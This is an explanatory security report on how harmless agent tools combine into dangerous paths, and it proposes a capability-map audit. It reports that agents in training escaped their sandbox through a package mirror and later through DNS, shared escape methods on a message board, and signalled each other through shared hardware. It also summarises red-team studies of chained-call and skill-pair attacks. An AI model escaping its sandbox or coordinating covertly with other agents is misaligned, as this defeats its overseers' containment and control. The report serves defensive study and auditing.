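In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog similarly told its customers after the incident to assume that agents will find and use any resource within reach. Its main argument, however, is that the speed of fixes now matters most in security, and that it fixed these flaws quickly. That is a convenient position for a vendor whose product had the flaws. Faster fixes would have shortened the agents' access to the internet but left the original message board in place, because the board didn't depend on a flaw.

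### Whether this was only a software flaw

One could object that the incident has little to do with combining tools. The agents exploited security flaws in the mirror, and without those flaws it would only have fetched packages.

Without the flaws in the mirror's software, the agents could have used the mirror as a message board but not as a route to the internet. The Git and file servers were different, because a path to running programs could remain even after the maintainers had fixed every defect. The mirror's software also had plenty of flaws. In late August, JFrog published several more, including a critical one that could give an attacker administrative access.

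But the flaws let agents out of the sandbox only because OpenAI had connected the mirror to both the agents and the internet. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but they didn't cover the mirror, and the agent then got out through it. If OpenAI had filled the mirror with packages in advance and disconnected it from the internet, the same flaws might have let agents take over the mirror, but agents would not have been able to reach the internet through it.

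The granted function also made the flaws more useful, because an agent that found one could pass the method on to hundreds of others. Normally, a sandboxed agent can use a flaw it finds only for its own task. OpenAI says the agents that got online on May 26 relied partly on information from the message board.

OpenAI's rebuilt mirror, with the known flaws fixed, came online early on July 6. Its new restrictions blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. When agents can find new flaws themselves, a sandbox shouldn't depend on a large, complex service having no flaws.

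Another objection is that the models were at fault. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models didn't act as their developers intended, as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and agent software of its public products, with no change to the mirror. Still, even a rare behaviour may occur many times when tens of thousands of agents run at once, and agents that share a message board can all use what one of them discovers.

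### Changes to indirect paths and supporting services

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but agents could still reach shared services, cloud systems and private network links that led outside. Its plan from August therefore covers indirect network paths, which are routes through some other machine or service that has the access an agent lacks. OpenAI describes these changes:

- Research systems may connect only to a tightly controlled list of approved destinations, and OpenAI is limiting the alternative routes through shared services.
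- High-risk workloads may have neither direct nor indirect internet access. Where a task requires web content, they may use a cached service.
- Separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding network enforce these limits, and neither an agent nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network boundary.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk workloads can still reach.

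These measures didn't close every route. On September 20, a model in training got out of its offline environment through a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and resumed it on October 1, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). DNS is also a helper service, but a reviewer could easily leave it off the list because it is so ordinary.

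OpenAI also set teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses in the research environment. It had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, which record what systems do and check who is using them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these connections, which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI adds that none of the flaws gave agents an easy route they could use without its monitors noticing. The flaws were therefore less dangerous than their number suggests, provided that someone acts on what the monitors detect, which didn't happen in June. The agents also found that they could signal to each other through the processor hardware they shared.

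OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors. By November it was monitoring all internal model use that involved tools, and it acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The largest change is that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of saved web pages. Agents can still browse and search these pages, but no service has to fetch anything from outside to answer their requests. OpenAI plans to keep this arrangement until better safeguards justify more access, but hasn't specified what those safeguards would be.

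## Experiments that measure the risk of combinations

The file server, the Git server and the package mirror show that ordinary tools can combine dangerously, but not how often this happens or whether some agents are more prone to it than others. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure this by running agents through hundreds of test cases and counting the harmful outcomes. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

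Each tool in these experiments looks harmless on its own, whereas a reviewer can in principle catch a tool that is malicious from the start by inspecting it individually.

### Harmless calls that add up

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could lead an agent to a harmful outcome through requests that each look reasonable. The attacker is the user, for example someone who has taken over an employee's account, so the experiment doesn't involve prompt injection. In one example, the requests look like routine storage housekeeping, but together they destroy the only copy of an important document.

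Language models built the 483 cases:

1. A planning model read a description of a simulated workplace and its tools, then proposed a chain of two to six tool calls. Only the last call was supposed to be harmful.
2. A checking model ran each call in the simulation and revised any that failed.
3. A writing model composed user messages that would naturally lead to every call except the last. With the calls and their results, these messages formed the history of a conversation that had never taken place.
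4. The agent under test received this history. An attacking model then had up to three messages to persuade it to make the last call.

A judging model scored how close the agent came, and only the top score counted as a success. GPT-4.1 played every role except the writer. Four detailed simulations covered banking, travel, office work and spam filters, and another 62 were simpler.

Across eight agents, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases after the first message and 91.2% after the third. Seven agents ended above 90%. The eighth, Magistral Small, rarely refused requests but ended at 77.8%, mostly because it couldn't complete some of them.

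Running every chain in the simulation strengthens this design because it shows that the tools can produce the planned result, but it doesn't show that the judge scored the agents correctly. The same model planned most of the attack and graded it, and Li and colleagues leave grading by other models and people to future work.

The combination also explains less of the success than the overall success rate suggests. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues compared the full attack with a single message that had the same goal but no invented history. The single message succeeded in 72.8% of cases and the full attack in 95.1%. The history therefore added at most about 22 percentage points, and some of that difference probably came from the extra attempts.

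Success also fell sharply outside the simulations. Li and colleagues ran 32 tasks on real MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker could see only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. GPT-4.1 carried out the attack in 35.5% of these tasks when the attacker had a prepared chain and 12.5% without one. The difference is about seven tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but the chains do seem to help the attacker.

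The defences in the study were all extra instructions to the model. One was to list everyone an action might affect and weigh the harms against the benefits, considering the whole conversation. Another was to summarise what the user had been trying to achieve. ToolShield, a method from earlier research, supplied guidelines based on previous attacks in the same simulations.

| Extra instructions to GPT-4.1 | Success after first message | Success after third message |
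|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Weigh harms and benefits | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Summarise the user's intent | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| ToolShield guidelines | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits made a large difference at first, but most of it disappeared once the attacker could try again. ToolShield held up better, but it had already been exposed to attacks on the same tools. The attacker did 7 to 10 points worse when Li and colleagues showed it the exact text of the defence, because it started arguing around the instructions, which made the agent suspicious. It would have done better by relying on the invented history.

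None of these defences limits what the tools can do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an interpreter that blocks certain sequences or a sandbox that contains their effects.

### Adding and removing one factor at a time

To find which parts of a combination matter, CCL-Bench, a testing method from the 2026 paper *Unsafe Only in Combination*, turns existing security tests into matched versions that differ in what the agent can access. Comparing a whole chain with its last request doesn't reveal this. The method's main example uses the three parts of the lethal trifecta: untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out.

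Each part can be present or absent, which gives eight versions of a task. Call the parts A, B and C, and let r stand for the attack success rate. The three-factor interaction is:

r(ABC) − r(AB) − r(AC) − r(BC) + r(A) + r(B) + r(C) − r(none)

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks never succeed when all three parts are absent. They succeed 1% of the time with any one part, 3% with any two, and 40% with all three. The interaction is then:

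40 − 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 34 percentage points

Each part alone adds 1 percentage point. Each pair reaches 3%, which is 1 point more than the sum of its two parts. The three single effects and three pair effects add up to 6%, but the actual rate with all three parts is 40%, so the other 34 points appear only when the agent has all three. A test of single tools would have found a risk of 1%, and a test of every pair would have found only 3%.

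The interaction can be misleading without the eight rates used to calculate it. Suppose instead that any one part is enough for a 40% success rate, and that adding the others changes nothing. The formula gives 40 − 120 + 120 − 0 = 40 points, more than in the first example, even though the attack doesn't need a combination. A coding agent could come close to this pattern if several of its tools each let it run any program.

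The figure is also less precise than a single success rate because it combines the errors in every version's success rate. With 100 independent runs of each version, the 34-point figure in the first example would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The number of versions doubles with each added factor, so ten tools would need 1,024. The method therefore suits a few broad categories better than a long list of tools.

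In tests published with CCL-Bench, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 27.03% of the time. CAPSPLIT-IB, the defence published with CCL-Bench, reduced this to 1.18%.

### Pairs of skills from public registries

Skills, the reusable instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, often come with code. People share them through public registries, some of which scan each skill for malicious content. An agent with several skills can use them all in one session, so three studies from 2026 examined what the scans miss.

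Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common dangerous pairs of skills are. They collected 1,520 skills from the registry ClawHub and used software to label what each could do, such as read files, contact the network or start programs. They then listed ten dangerous combinations of these abilities. More than half of the skills, 869, had one of the combinations on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of these the two skills together had a dangerous combination.

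Most of those were false alarms. The software matched words and phrases, so a note that a skill needed no passwords could count as access to passwords. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 matches, used two language models to assess them, and had a person make the final decision. They estimate that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Under a further assumption about pairs that match several combinations, about 4% of all pairs would be dangerous.

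Even that estimate depends on one reviewer, who saw the models' opinions before deciding. The two models agreed on 159 of the 200 matches, and the reviewer sided with them in all 159. Either the models were very accurate or the reviewer deferred to them. A second reviewer who couldn't see the models' opinions would help show which.

The combination closest to an execution path, writing files and starting programs, appeared in 1,022 pairs, or about 0.5%. Five of the 20 sampled matches were real. The 0.5% figure doesn't mean few users have such a path, because Wang and colleagues had set aside every skill that could do both by itself.

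Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Runaway Reaction* by running pairs of skills in a sandbox with an agent. From 4,000 public skills, they chose 560 pairs whose combined functions might produce one of eight kinds of harm, such as credential theft. They counted a success only if the harmful effect occurred, regardless of the agent's report.

When the request described only an innocent task, 17.0% of the chosen pairs caused the harm, compared with 3.1% of pairs picked at random. For example, 12 of 70 chosen pairs secretly ran a program, compared with 2 of 70 random pairs. Zhou and colleagues then rewrote the skills' instructions to make the pairs work together better, which raised the average rate of harm to 52.3%. Three security scanners still passed more than 90% of the rewritten skills. However, these skills are a less convincing example of harmless parts because the researchers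 had changed them to cause harm.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built cases around three ways in which one skill can influence the next. They judged harm by changes in a mock environment:

- **A skill supplies a target.** In 150 cases, one skill could find things and another could act on them. A case counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the same target it had found. On average, this happened in 33.6% of runs with neutral instructions.
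- **A skill supplies trust.** In 401 cases, a security-review skill endorsed something harmful before the agent decided whether to install it. Harmful installations rose from 1.1% to 83.9%.
- **A skill supplies apparent permission.** In 118 cases, the agent had to approve or reject a risky request. It approved 15.7% after reading unrelated material and 34.0% after another skill had given advice that sounded like approval, but wasn't.

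With only one skill, the first group produced harm in at most 1.4% of runs on average. The scoring rule almost guarantees a large contrast, because a skill that only finds things can't change anything and a skill that only acts hasn't been given a target. The informative result is how often an agent connects the two without being told to.

The installation results are harder to interpret because an agent is supposed to take a security review seriously. If it ignored every favourable review, the review skill would be useless. The installations went wrong because nothing checked whether the favourable review deserved that much trust. An agent's designer could require stronger evidence than another skill's opinion before the agent installs anything.

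### Whether the skills cause the harm

Studies disagree about whether adding skills makes an agent more willing to do harm. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, changing only which skills were installed. Installing a dangerous pair of skills didn't make the models more compliant. They agreed in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills, 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair.

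*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers gave five models harmful requests from three existing sets of tests, with and without useful skills that contained no harmful instructions. The skills raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by an average of 10.3 points, and also raised success on legitimate tasks by 10.3 points.

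The difference probably comes from what the models had to do. Wang and colleagues gave the models no tools and recorded only whether they agreed in text to a simple, explicit request, so skills could hardly help. Zhang and colleagues set multi-step tasks, where a good procedure makes success more likely whatever the purpose. In their tests, skills that matched the task led to unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs, randomly chosen skills in 43.4%, and unrelated text of the same length in 39.1%. A skill's relevance therefore seems to matter more than its mere presence.

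A result about combinations may mean that two skills create an outcome neither could produce alone, or only that they make the agent better at something its other tools already allowed. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, the agents had a shell, so they could already download and run programs before anyone added a skill.

### What attack success rates do and do not show

An attack success rate applies to a particular set of cases, which researchers usually choose because they expect the attack to work. In STAC, the checking model revised any chain that failed to run. Zhou and colleagues' chosen pairs caused harm more than five times as often as random ones. Selecting cases this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the resulting rate can't be used to estimate how many real sessions go wrong. *SafeClawBench* (2026), another set of controlled tests, gives the same warning about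 its own scores and describes them as comparative measurements.

Xie and colleagues express the risk of a path as the chance that the agent takes it multiplied by the chance of harm once it does. Estimating the risk in a deployed system also requires knowing how often users have the necessary tools and how often a task or an attacker leads the agent towards the path. In a hypothetical example, if an attack works 90% of the time but only one session in 10,000 offers the opportunity, harm would occur in 9 of every 100,000 sessions. Test cases measure how often the attack works but not how often the opportunity arises. They also tend to leave out approval prompts, monitoring and network limits, which would stop some attacks.

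A low success rate can also be misleading, because an attacker may try many times and a company may run thousands of agents. OpenAI had tens of thousands running when some of them got through the package mirror. If an attack works in 1.3% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰, or about 73%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since an agent may resist one task every time and fail another every time, but a rate near 1% is still a poor reason to leave an execution path open.

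Counting only completed attacks can also hide harm. Zhang and colleagues compared runs of the same harmful requests with and without skills. Of the 151 that were safe without skills, 50 included an unsafe action with skills, but in 24 of those 50 the agent never completed the harmful goal. An attack success rate would have counted these 24 as failed attacks, even though the agent had already done something unsafe. For example, an agent that copies private files to a public folder has exposed them even if it then fails to send the link.

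These rates are most useful for comparing tests that differ in only one thing, such as the model, a defence or a tool. Comparing the 91.2% from STAC with the 17.0% from *Runaway Reaction* would be meaningless, because the attackers, tasks and definitions of success all differ.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

The eight models in STAC all date from 2025 or earlier, so its 91.2% is not evidence about the models of late 2026. Xie and colleagues included models from 2026 in their tests, and the results give little reason to assume either that the problem has gone away or that every model still has it.

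| Model | Harm when one skill supplies a target | Harmful installation after an endorsement | Risky approvals, unrelated material → approving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested | 2.9% → 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
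| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% → 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested | 26.9% → 43.1% |

GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4 but combined the skills harmfully about eleven times as often. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted false endorsements much better than Opus 4.5 but was slightly worse on the other two measures after another skill had influenced it. Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on one measure and the worst possible score on another, so a model's resistance to one kind of combination doesn't predict its resistance to another.

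Greater ability may increase the risk. Zhou and colleagues compared five models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8, and attribute much of the variation between them to how well each understood and connected the skills' functions. Magistral Small's low score in STAC had a similar cause. A better model will make fewer mistakes in a long chain of calls, so it will complete more harmful chains unless it also gets better at recognising where they lead.

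Some newer models seem to recognise this risk. When Wang and colleagues asked three Claude models to download a program and run it, Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps in all nine attempts. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight attempts and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. But the test covered only one explicit request and three models from one company, and refusing an explicit request is weak evidence of how a model would handle a chain in which no single message looks suspicious.

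A developer who switches models therefore has to repeat such tests, preferably with the tools and instructions the agent will actually use. The outcomes the tools make possible don't depend on the model, so an auditor can work them out separately.

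## Auditing a tool set against its intended use

An audit of a tool set compares the intended outcomes with the outcomes the tools can produce. The auditor assumes the agent might make any call its tools allow, in any order, rather than trying to predict what the model will do.

The audit has six steps:

1. Write down the intended use.
2. List every tool, account, writable location and helper service.
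3. Record what each of these needs and what it makes possible.
4. Compute everything the agent can reach.
5. Subtract the intended use, which leaves the excess.
6. Remove, split or confine tools to reduce the excess, then repeat from step 2.

### What goes on the lists

An audit starts by writing down the intended use, because people who have already studied the tools tend to describe whatever those tools do. The description should list outcomes, such as "staff can see a preview of the new pages". If it listed "the agent can run the build", everything a build can do would count as intended before anyone had found out what that was.

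The inventory in step 2 should come from the running system, because design documents go out of date. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a plugin that developers tried and replaced with a better one but left connected. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions nobody reviewed after its first deployment. An attacker who took over one of the agent's minor tools could approve payments.

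The list should include accounts because a running program inherits the rights of the account it uses. OWASP warns about tools that should open one user's documents but connect through an account that can open everyone's. For each writable location, the auditor asks which programs read the files there and whether any of them treats a file as instructions. An auditor who asked this would have noticed Git's settings folder. Helper services, such as the package mirror that "install packages" relies on, are easy to miss.

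For step 3, the auditor can use the contract format from *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026). Each tool's contract states what must be true before the tool works and what is true afterwards. The format comes from classical planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. One tool may need several entries, because the auditor also lists functions that the agent isn't supposed to use. If a tool for reading documents can also delete them, deletion gets an entry.

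Iyer and Suresh Babu also label each tool's risk as low, medium or high. Two people labelled the tools in their test collection, considering whether an action can be undone, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers anything of value. When they disagreed, the tool got the higher label. But the researchers concede that labels for single tools don't capture dangerous sequences. An auditor can use the labels to decide what to fix first, but needs the contracts to find combinations.

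### Computing what the agent can reach

Let F₀ be the set of facts that hold at the start, such as "the agent can reach the package registry". The computation then runs in rounds:

```
Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ plus the effects of every tool whose requirements are all in Fₖ
stop when Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ
excess = final set − intended use
```

In each round, the audit finds the tools whose requirements are met and adds the facts those tools make possible. The new facts may meet the requirements of more tools, whose results are added in the next round. The subtraction also includes the starting facts, so a password left in the agent's environment by mistake counts as excess from the beginning.

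A real agent usually calls tools one after another, while a round adds the effects of all usable tools at once. The final set of facts is the same either way because, in this model, calling a tool only adds facts and never stops another tool from working.

The computation always ends for a finite list of tools, because the list mentions a finite number of facts and every round except the last adds at least one. The number of tools sets a tighter limit, since a round can add a fact only if some tool has just become usable, and each tool becomes usable only once. With 20 tools and one entry for each, at most 20 rounds add facts and one more confirms that nothing is left. At 20 checks per round, that is at most 420 checks.

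Checking groups by hand takes far longer. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. Someone who checked every pair and triple would still miss a path that needs four tools. The computation finds paths of any length because each round builds on the one before.

The auditor fixes the list of facts in advance, so this model can't keep growing as the systems in the general safety question can. Even if an agent creates a thousand files in a folder, the model still contains only one fact about them, "the agent controls files in this folder."

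If the auditor also records which tools can produce each fact, the result is the capability map. The map should list every such tool, because a repair that blocks one may leave others that can still produce the fact.

### A documentation agent

Suppose a company keeps its product's code in a private repository that includes a docs folder. An agent keeps the documentation up to date with five tools, which let it read the repository, write to the docs folder, build the docs, install packages and post comments. The build runs under an account that holds keys for the company's cloud services, and the agent receives the build's output. The comment tool can post on an internal review page and on public pages where customers report problems.

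The company wants five outcomes:

- The agent has the private code in its conversation, so that it can describe the code correctly.
- The documentation pages are up to date.
- The packages that the build needs are present.
- Staff can see a preview.
- Staff can read the agent's comments.

F₀ contains the repository, the docs folder, the package registry and the comment pages, all of which the company meant to provide. The auditor then records these entries:

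| Tool or account | Needs, beyond F₀ | Makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Nothing | Private code in the conversation |
| Write to the docs folder | Nothing | Updated pages; a changed build configuration |
| Install packages | Nothing | The packages the build needs; any other package |
| Build the docs | Nothing | A preview for staff |
| Build the docs | A changed build configuration | Any program runs |
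| Build the docs | Any other package | Any program runs |
| Post comments | Nothing | Comments for staff |
| Post comments | Private code in the conversation | Private code in public comments |
| Post comments | The account's keys in the conversation | The account's keys in public comments |
| Build account | Any program runs | The account's keys in the conversation; data sent to any server; a changed build configuration; any other package |

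The build tool needs three entries. Its purpose is to turn pages into a preview. But the docs folder also contains the build configuration, which in this project is a file written in a programming language. The build executes this file every time, for instance to work out the product's current version number. Some real documentation generators do the same. The write tool handles the configuration as ordinary text, so the agent can put any program there:

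```
agent --writes--> build configuration --build executes--> any program
```

The build also loads packages, which runs their code, so installing a package gives the agent another way to run a program.

The computation takes five rounds:

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private code in the conversation; updated pages; a changed build configuration; the packages the build needs; any other package; a preview for staff; comments for staff |
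| 2 | Any program runs; private code in public comments |
| 3 | The account's keys in the conversation; data sent to any server |
| 4 | The account's keys in public comments |
| 5 | None |

The agent can reach seven outcomes beyond the five intended. None of the five tools accepts a command from the agent, yet the agent can run any program by the second round. It can publish the account's keys in four rounds by changing the configuration, running the build, receiving the keys in the build's output and posting them. A reviewer who looked only at pairs of tools would have trouble finding this path.

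### Three repairs

The auditor makes three changes, one after another, and recomputes after each:

| Change | Excess outcomes left |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Split the write tool so that it accepts pages but not the build configuration | 7 |
| Remove the package tool and have staff install a fixed list of packages | 1 |
| Confine the comment tool to the internal review page | 0 |

Splitting the write tool leaves the excess unchanged. The agent can still install a package whose code runs during the build, and that code can change the configuration directly, without the write tool. Removing only the package tool would have failed in a similar way, because a program in the build configuration could download any package.

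After both changes, the agent has no recorded way to run a program of its choosing, so six of the seven outcomes disappear. The seventh, private code in public comments, remains because it requires only reading and commenting, but confining the comment tool removes it.

The auditor should also check that the final tool set still covers the whole intended use, because a repair can stop the agent from doing its job. Here, all five outcomes are still possible, but a member of staff has to choose and install any new package the documentation needs.

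### What the map gets wrong

Some paths on a capability map are false alarms. Some appear because the computation never removes a fact. If a manager gives the agent a code that authorizes one public comment, the authorization stays on the map permanently. Others appear because entries may leave out a requirement. If the company builds only from a human-reviewed copy of the docs folder, a map that omits the review would still show the path through the configuration file.

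Facts defined too broadly also cause false alarms. "Private code in the conversation", for example, covers both a trade secret and a file that the company published years ago. Labelling tools automatically, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of public skills, causes false alarms too. An auditor who writes the entries by hand should do better, but a long list of impossible paths may still lead people to ignore the map or remove useful tools. It's best to correct a false alarm by adding the missing requirement to the entry, because deleting the path from the results would keep it hidden if the requirement later changed.

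Omissions are more dangerous. A map has no entry for an undocumented function or an unknown flaw. Iyer and Suresh Babu list incorrect contracts among the failures their method doesn't prevent.

The repaired documentation agent shows how much one entry can matter. Suppose the build also runs the code samples inside the pages, so that it can print their results. The auditor didn't know this, and the map is missing the following entry:

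| Tool | Needs | Makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Build the docs | Updated pages | Any program runs |

Adding it raises the excess from zero to five, because the agent can run any program, obtain the account's keys, send data to any server, change the configuration and install any package. The company can't solve this by removing the agent's access to the pages, because updating them is its job. It could turn off the code samples or run the build in a sandbox with no keys or network. The sandbox would have been worth having even when the map showed no excess, because it limits the harm from entries the auditor missed.

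Even without knowing a component's specific flaws, an auditor can record what would happen if it failed completely. For a package mirror, the auditor would record that an agent able to send requests to the mirror can reach everything the mirror can reach. At OpenAI, this would have shown internet access on the map before anyone found the flaws. Applying the same assumption to every component would make almost everything appear reachable and the map useless, so it makes most sense for large, complex services that stand between the agent and something it must not reach.

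### Testing the live system

Tests in a running environment can correct both kinds of error. The tester needs a copy of the system with the same tools, settings and accounts, but with fake keys and no real customer data.

To check a suspected false alarm, the tester tries to follow the path. If the attempt succeeds, the path is real. If it fails, the tester has to find out why, because a later attempt may succeed. Cyata's first attempt to run a program through the Git server failed, for example, but a later one worked. The tester can record a known obstacle on the map as a requirement for the path, but shouldn't remove a path because of an unexplained failure.

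The tester looks for omissions by running agents on ordinary and hostile tasks and recording every file they change, program they start and connection they open. Any recorded event that the map doesn't allow means the map is missing an entry. In the documentation example, a program that starts when only a page has changed would show that the build runs code samples. The tester can also plant fake keys and search comments, conversations and network traffic for them.

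However, tests only cover what happens while they run. The map covers every sequence of the functions on it, including those no tester thought of, but not sequences that use other functions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sandbox tests and red teaming before deployment, and repeated evaluations as tools, models and access change. It also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that gaps in current methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a path doesn't exist.

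Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argues in an article from the software security company ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh on every run. He would rather focus on detecting failures quickly and learning from them. His argument is a good reason not to treat a few well-behaved runs as proof of safety, but it has less force against a capability map, which doesn't predict behaviour. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth says that what a fooled model can do depends on its permissions, which can be deterministic even when the model isn't. Maccherone's advice still applies to whatever the map leaves out, which only monitoring will catch.

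An audit goes out of date when anything on its lists changes. A new version of a tool may have a new function, and an administrator may give an account another right for an unrelated job, as happened with the Tymshare compiler. A computer can repeat the computation in almost no time, so most of the work is keeping the lists accurate.

### What published frameworks ask for

Several organisations publish frameworks for reviewing agents. The frameworks differ in how much they cover combinations of tools, and none of those below is legally binding.

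The 2025 edition of OWASP's list attributes excessive agency to tools with too many functions, overly broad permissions, or too much freedom to act without approval. Following its advice would remove much of the documentation agent's excess agency. A reviewer would probably limit the comment tool to the internal page and take the cloud keys away from the build account. But the advice deals with one tool at a time and doesn't cover what the tools can do together. For example, OWASP recommends replacing a general shell with a tool that only writes files. This is good advice, but the documentation agent already has such a tool and can still execute code through it, because the build runs what it writes.

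Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August. According to ReversingLabs, a vote by practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking and incident records determine the rest. The rise may therefore reflect practitioners' concern more than recorded harm. The new edition's main recommendation is to expect that someone will fool the model, and to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when that happens. An audit of reachable outcomes also assumes that someone will fool the model.

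OWASP also has a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce its ten risks, including tool misuse and unexpected code execution, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a vendor's guide to tool misuse, includes chains of calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, organisations should use the list for threat modelling (a structured search for ways a system could fail or be attacked) before deploying an agent. Doing so would give a team a reason to look for harmful combinations, but it would still need a way to find the ones in its own tool set.

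Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They use "capability" to mean a kind of action, such as executing code, managing files or searching the internet. They find kinds of action easier to govern than individual tools because many search tools do much the same thing, and one server may do many different things.

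Under this framework, a developer declares an agent's capabilities on a form and a central team checks the declaration. Each capability carries risks listed in a shared register. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and requires controls for those that reach its thresholds. In one worked example, a research assistant starts with 38 risks, of which ten reach the thresholds and require 17 controls. A hypothetical agent that builds and deploys web applications starts with 48 risks, of which 25 reach the thresholds.

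Khoo and colleagues mention risks from the interaction of two or more capabilities, but only among the residual risks that may remain after an organisation applies its controls. That is late for the documentation agent. Its developer might see the build as a formatting step and never declare that the agent can execute code. The assessment would then omit the risks of code execution unless the central team noticed. The thresholds could also exclude rare but severe outcomes, since the research assistant's company ignores any risk with a likelihood below 4, even a catastrophic one.

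The framework does have a practical advantage. Khoo and colleagues think that a detailed, customised assessment of every agent is unsustainable in the long run, and that threat modelling is too complex for developers without security training. A capability map takes more effort than a form, but an organisation can reuse a tool's entries for every agent that has the tool. The organisation could also add a question to the form about which programs act on the files an agent can change.

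In government guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, that risks often emerge from interactions between components, and that analysing components separately is "insufficient". They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the actions and interactions that could cause them.

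The guidance recommends analysing combinations but doesn't explain how to do so for a set of tools. The recommendation appears in a chapter on future risks, addressed to security practitioners and researchers. The checklists for people who develop and deploy agents focus on measures such as least privilege, approved tools, human approval and monitoring. One prerequisite in the appendix comes close to what the documentation agent's auditor needed. It requires organisations to use only components they fully understand, including the processes each may trigger.

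| Framework | What a reviewer examines | Treatment of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP on excessive agency, 2025 edition | Each tool's functions, permissions and freedom to act | No measure asks for a review of them |
| OWASP on agentic applications | Ten kinds of risk | Includes harmful chains under tool misuse |
| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | Components, system design and kinds of action | Mentions them as a residual risk |
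| Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | The whole system, including people and hardware | Recommends analysing them but doesn't require it |

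## Automated searches for dangerous combinations

A manual audit requires someone who knows what every tool does and has time to write it down. Some programs automate part of this work by searching the tools' names and descriptions for known dangerous combinations. Others analyze the tools' source code, trace data from one tool to the next, and then run the agent to check the results.

### Toxic flow analysis

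Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025, a month after the security company Snyk announced that it was acquiring the firm, according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). A toxic flow is a sequence of calls that lets an attacker do damage with tools that are harmless individually. The search for such flows is part of a free program, first called MCP-scan and now Agent Scan. Snyk describes how a scan works:

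1. Agent Scan finds the configuration files of agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, which list their MCP servers and skills.
2. It asks the user for permission to start each local server.
3. It starts the servers and retrieves the names and descriptions of their tools.
4. It sends these to Snyk for analysis and shows the user a report.

The third step is itself risky because starting a server means running somebody else's program. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that malicious code in a server's startup routine runs before the scan is complete. Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers inside a sandbox.

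The analysis gives tools labels according to the part they could play in an attack. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines four:

| Label | What the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Return text that an attacker may have written | Fetch a web page |
| Private data | Show the agent private information | Read a file on the user's computer |
| Public sink | Send information where an attacker can get it | Write to a public repository |
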